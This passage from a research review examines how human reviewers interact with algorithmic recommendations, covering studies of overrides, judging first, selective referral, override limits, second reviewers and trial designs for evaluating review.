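where A is the strength of the system's evidence and T is the total strength of the system's evidence, the reviewer's evidence and the background knowledge about such cases. The first term would be the whole error if the evidence were all separate, and the second is the cost of overlap. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the reviewer's evidence and the background knowledge each have a strength of 1. It shows which arrangement has the smallest error as the system's strength rises.

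| Overlap | Reviewer alone is best | Reviewer with system is best | System alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In the middle row, a weak system makes the reviewer worse, a somewhat better one helps, and a strong one should decide alone. The helpful stage is short, and a better model won't necessarily lengthen it, because a model that draws more evidence from the same sources will have roughly the same overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest training systems to predict what people miss. Software could also show which parts of an output rest on facts the reviewer hasn't seen. All of this is still theory, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real settings to later work.

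### Stepping in at the wrong time

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a maths test. For each prediction, participants saw nine facts about the student and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their recommendations were nearly identical. They randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the recommendations and 184 to a group that could change them.

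Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63 percent of the time, and their predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 for those who could not. The loss is small, but it is worrying that they changed only 60 percent of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, against 64 percent of the rest. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3. They were also more confident in their predictions than the participants who could not make changes.

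This doesn't show that the participants were careless, because they saw only the nine facts the model used. The model makes large errors when a student differs from others with the same profile, and the profile doesn't reveal the difference. A teacher who knew the student might have caught some of these errors. Sele and Chugunova note that the accuracy of adjustments may depend on the reviewer's expertise and information.

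### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change decisions without telling the reviewer anything new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where judges setting bail already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set cash bail for people at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how it calculated risk. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest. In cases near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

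Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see that these people were low-risk without a score, so better information can't explain the rise.

Albright argues that judges follow the recommendation partly to avoid blame. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation shares the blame, but a judge who departs from it takes all the blame. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges treating the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In either case, the Montana guide's preference for "starting point" over "recommendation" may have practical effects.

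There is evidence that reviewers follow systems, but also plenty that they don't. Albright cites several studies in which professionals, including the hiring managers and mid-Atlantic judges discussed earlier, frequently overruled algorithms. The same reviewer can give too much weight to wrong outputs and too little to right ones. Training reviewers to trust the system less would reduce the first error but increase the second, so a good remedy has to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

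### Recording a judgement first

The most common proposal is to have reviewers record their own decision before the software shows them the system's. They can then compare the system's output with a judgment based on the case itself.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested whether trainee teachers do better when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error, and a panel of experts had reviewed them all beforehand. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had judged first as for those who had not. When it was sound, their odds were 18 percent lower, but the plausible range ran from 40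 percent lower to 13 percent higher, so judging first may or may not have reduced accuracy in those cases.

Agudo and colleagues' results are less encouraging. One group of participants judged first, then saw the system's wrong rating and gave a final judgement. The share who were right fell from 66 to 43 percent after they saw the rating. That final share was not significantly higher than the 34 percent among participants who saw the rating before judging.

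Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it raises accuracy by 15 points when the system is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the system is right. Over 100 cases, if the system is wrong half the time, as in Yan's experiment, judging first adds 7.5 correct decisions and loses 2.5. If the system is wrong in only 10 cases, judging first adds 1.5 and loses 4.5. The gains and losses are equal when the system is wrong a quarter of the time.

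In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 percent, so doctors had little need for an independent first opinion to protect them from its mistakes.

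Judging first also added about a minute and a half to a ten-minute case among doctors who followed the instructions. People who judge first become attached to their answer. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. A reviewer who does this uses the system mainly for reassurance. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the model's supposedly independent analysis drifted towards the doctor's answer when the doctor had typed it in first, so the system should produce its output before it receives the reviewer's.

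Having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's output creates a useful record, even where it does little for accuracy. When a reviewer agrees with an output they have already seen, nobody can tell whether they copied it or would have reached the same answer alone. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that collected a first choice to measure precisely how often people adopt recommendations. An agency with both judgements on record can also combine them by formula, so the reviewer doesn't have to allow for the evidence the two judgements share.

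### Referring only uncertain cases

Reviewers do the most harm where the system is nearly always right, because almost any change they make is a mistake. Selective referral keeps them away from those cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets this out as a problem of choosing a confidence threshold. For a single case, the idea amounts to referring it when

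expected harm if the system decides > expected harm if a reviewer decides + cost of the review

The agency also has to keep referrals within its reviewers' capacity and set a maximum error rate for each type of case.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications. It is wrong on 2 percent of the 700 it is confident about and on 35 percent of the other 300, which makes 14 + 105 = 119 errors. A reviewer who is wrong on 20 percent of cases would make 200 errors by deciding all of them. If the reviewer decides only the uncertain 300, the total is 14 + 60 = 74. The reviewer is much less accurate than the system overall but still removes more than a third of its errors. The gain disappears if the reviewer's error rate on the uncertain cases is as high as the system's, so an agency would have to check that rate.

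Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found support for referral in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount.

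Errors in high-confidence cases remain, and reviewers don't see them. In the example there are 14, and the people affected can only appeal. An agency can estimate how many such errors there are by also sending reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases, without marking which ones they are.

Reviewers may also misread a missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found this mixed result for clinicians when an AI withheld its less certain predictions. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

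Companies have begun to use reviewers' behaviour to decide which steps need review. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that learns from the steps human operators accept or override. It then runs the steps it is confident about without asking, but still needs approval for higher-risk actions. Collecting the data takes little extra work because operators produce it while doing their jobs. However, the system treats an accepted error as a correct step. If automation bias leads operators to accept errors, the system will learn to repeat them without an operator checking.

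### Limiting the number of overrides

A limit on overrides forces reviewers to save them for the cases that matter most. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a period. The best policy is to override only when the gain is larger than the value of keeping that override for later. With two weeks left and one override, that value is the average gain expected from using it in the second week.

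The best override rate depends on how uneven the gains are. Suppose an opportunity to override comes up every week. If each one is worth 10, the caseworker may as well use the override now. If nine in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91, the average is still 10, but the caseworker should skip the small ones and wait for a large one. Broken-leg cases look like the second kind. Pokharel and colleagues also proved that multiplying all the gains by the same number leaves the best override rate unchanged, because the value of waiting grows equally, so a low override rate doesn't show that little is at stake.

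No study described here has tested whether a limit improves decisions. The sales forecasts give some indirect support for one. Small adjustments went in the right direction much less often than large ones, and a limit would presumably discourage the small ones first. Federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval for overrides, which seems like a milder form of limit, and their overrides still made the predictions worse.

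A yearly limit on overrides disadvantages people whose cases are reviewed after the limit is reached. Two people with the same decisive fact in their favour could get different results because one applied early in the year and the other late. An agency can reduce this problem by exempting corrections of factual errors from the limit, since they need no judgement about how much a fact should count.

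### Asking for reasons, and slowing people down

"Cognitive forcing" steps in review software interrupt quick approval. They may make people wait, commit to an answer, or consider why the system might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the system's answer did. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most, which is a drawback if an agency is mainly worried about careless reviewers.

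Later results are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that made people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation, but only when their trust in it was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced overreliance and improved their decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of the three forcing steps tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the steps that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

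Writing down reasons is a slower version of the same step, and none of these experiments tested it in an agency. The probation records suggest that writing a reason doesn't by itself improve a decision, because officers often named things the score already measured. But the written reasons did reveal this overlap, and software could check each one against the system's inputs and show the officer when a factor, such as a drug problem, has already added points.

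If reviewers have to give written reasons only when they disagree with the algorithm, the requirement discourages disagreement. The agency can avoid this by also asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements.

### A second reviewer

Having several people review a case can cancel out some of their random errors, but only if they judge separately. An organization can get by with fewer reviews if it seeks a second opinion only when the first reviewer wants to override the algorithm, and lets the override stand only if the second reviewer independently agrees.

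Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer would override 60 percent of its errors and 10 percent of its correct outputs.

| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net change per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Two reviewers must agree separately | 3.6 | 0.9 | +2.7 |
| Second reviewer always agrees with the first | 6 | 9 | −3 |

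The second rule turns a loss into a gain with the same staff and skill. It needs only 15 second reviews per 100 cases. However, it leaves 2.4 more errors in place than a single reviewer would, so it suits cases where a wrong override is about as harmful as a missed error.

The gain from adding a second reviewer depends on the two judging independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and defers to it, as often seemed to happen on the Swiss asylum panels, the result is the same as having one reviewer. Reviewers also make similar mistakes when they read the same misleading document, so real gains would be smaller than those in the table.

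### Scoring overrides and choosing reviewers

An agency that records the system's output, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome can check whether overrides were correct. It should count both the errors reviewers miss and the errors they introduce. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases. One reviewer never overrides it. Another corrects six errors but spoils four correct outputs. The second reviewer leaves eight errors instead of ten, but has made four mistakes that a manager can see. If managers count only bad overrides, they will reward the reviewer who never overrides. This would make following the system even safer for reviewers and strengthen the incentive Albright describes.

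Scoring a reviewer fairly takes many cases. If a reviewer's overrides are right 60 percent of the time, the standard error after 25 overrides is about 10 percentage points, too large to distinguish the record from chance. After 100 overrides it is about 5 points, and the reviewer's skill starts to become detectable. A reviewer who overrides 5 percent of outputs has to handle 2,000 cases to reach 100 overrides. This is why three years of data identified the better mid-Atlantic judges only roughly.

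The selective labels problem also distorts scores. A later arrest can show that a judge was wrong to release someone, but no outcome can show that a judge was wrong to detain someone. Scoring only the visible outcomes would therefore favour strict judges regardless of skill. Courts that assign cases at random can instead compare judges' whole caseloads, adjusting for how many people each judge releases.

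A reviewer's seniority is a poor substitute for a record of accurate decisions. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied less on the system, but that helps only when the system is wrong. Among the mid-Atlantic judges, experience made no detectable difference to accuracy.

An agency can score overrides by category as well as by reviewer. The car-parts merchants did well on products whose sales were growing and badly on mature ones, so their employer could have let them override only on the growing products. Data builds up faster for a category than for one person, and nobody has to be told that they are a bad reviewer. Scores also give reviewers feedback, which most of them never get, though the evidence that feedback improves review is still limited.

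### Time, workload and access to the file

None of these measures will work if the reviewer doesn't have time to study the case. A reviewer with seven working hours and 40 files a day has ten and a half minutes for each. If a careful reading takes half an hour, the reviewer can handle only 14 files a day, so the agency must either refer only about a third of its cases or hire nearly three times as many reviewers. If it does neither, it will get quick approvals, and Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who make mistakes make larger ones when hurried.

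The file should include the facts the system used, so that the reviewer can spot a wrong entry, and relevant facts it lacked, such as a doctor's letter or a statement from the person affected. Without those missing facts, reviewers are in the same position as Sele and Chugunova's students. Reviewers also need to know how often the system is right in similar cases. RisCanvi doesn't show officials that only 18 percent of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

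*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the page of the medical notes that supports an output is therefore likely to help a reviewer more than a paragraph describing how the model works.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that a review policy should specify the evidence reviewers receive, the competence they need, when they should escalate a case, and what the log records. Under its proposed policy, reviewers could confirm, correct, abstain or escalate. The option to abstain matters because a reviewer with only "confirm" and "modify" buttons has to choose one even without enough information to judge. Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the algorithm, and NaviHealth's case managers were not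 while they had to stay within 1 percent of its prediction.

### How to compare review with no review

The cleanest trial randomly assigns cases to two groups, one where the system's output takes effect and one where a reviewer can change it. The car-parts retailer and the online fashion retailer did much the same when they blocked their staff's changes for some products.

Review changes only a few decisions, so an ordinary trial has to be very large to detect its effect. Suppose 20 percent of cases end badly, reviewers override 5 percent of outputs, and each override lowers the chance of a bad result by 10 percentage points. Review then lowers the overall rate of bad results from 20 to 19.5 percent. A trial would need about 200,000 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

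A better design randomises only the cases where the reviewer wants to override the system. A computer decides at random whether each override takes effect. Because cases where the reviewer agrees with the system add nothing to the comparison, the same effect would then show up in about 400 overrides, which would come from some 8,000 cases. However, reviewers who know about the random draw may try less hard. The agency should also exempt urgent cases and plain factual errors from the draw. It should report these exemptions, because the exempted overrides are probably the most valuable ones.

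Reviewers change as they use a system. They may come to trust it too much, stop noticing its alerts, or learn when to believe it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A trial that shows the same person the output in some cases and hides it in others can give a biased result, because what the person learns from the first group affects their decisions in the second. The trial with the Wisconsin judge used this design. Its researchers found no carry-over between cases, but their test may have been too weak to detect it.

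Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people instead of cases. Some would use the algorithm throughout, some would never use it, and others would either start or stop using it on staggered dates. This separates the effect of first using the algorithm from the effect of getting used to it, which together make up the total effect. Results from the people who stop would show whether relying on the algorithm has weakened their skill. The design tests how the algorithm helps people, so an agency studying human review would have to adapt it by starting and stopping the power to override on different dates in different offices. It could then see whether overrides get worse after six months of mostly correct outputs.

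The agency also needs an outcome it can observe whatever the decision was, such as the hospital admissions in the child-protection trial. Where no such outcome exists, independent experts can re-examine a random sample of cases without knowing whether a person or the system made the final decision. The agency should decide before the trial how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because this weighting may change whether the result favours review.

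For some decisions, a comparison group without review would be unlawful. European law restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects, and a decision where the reviewer's override is blocked may well count as one. An agency facing this limit can still run the system without showing reviewers its output, log every disagreement, and have the experts judge a sample of them. It can also randomly assign reviewers to different designs, such as judging before or after they see the output. This trial would show which form of review is better, but not whether either is better than no review.
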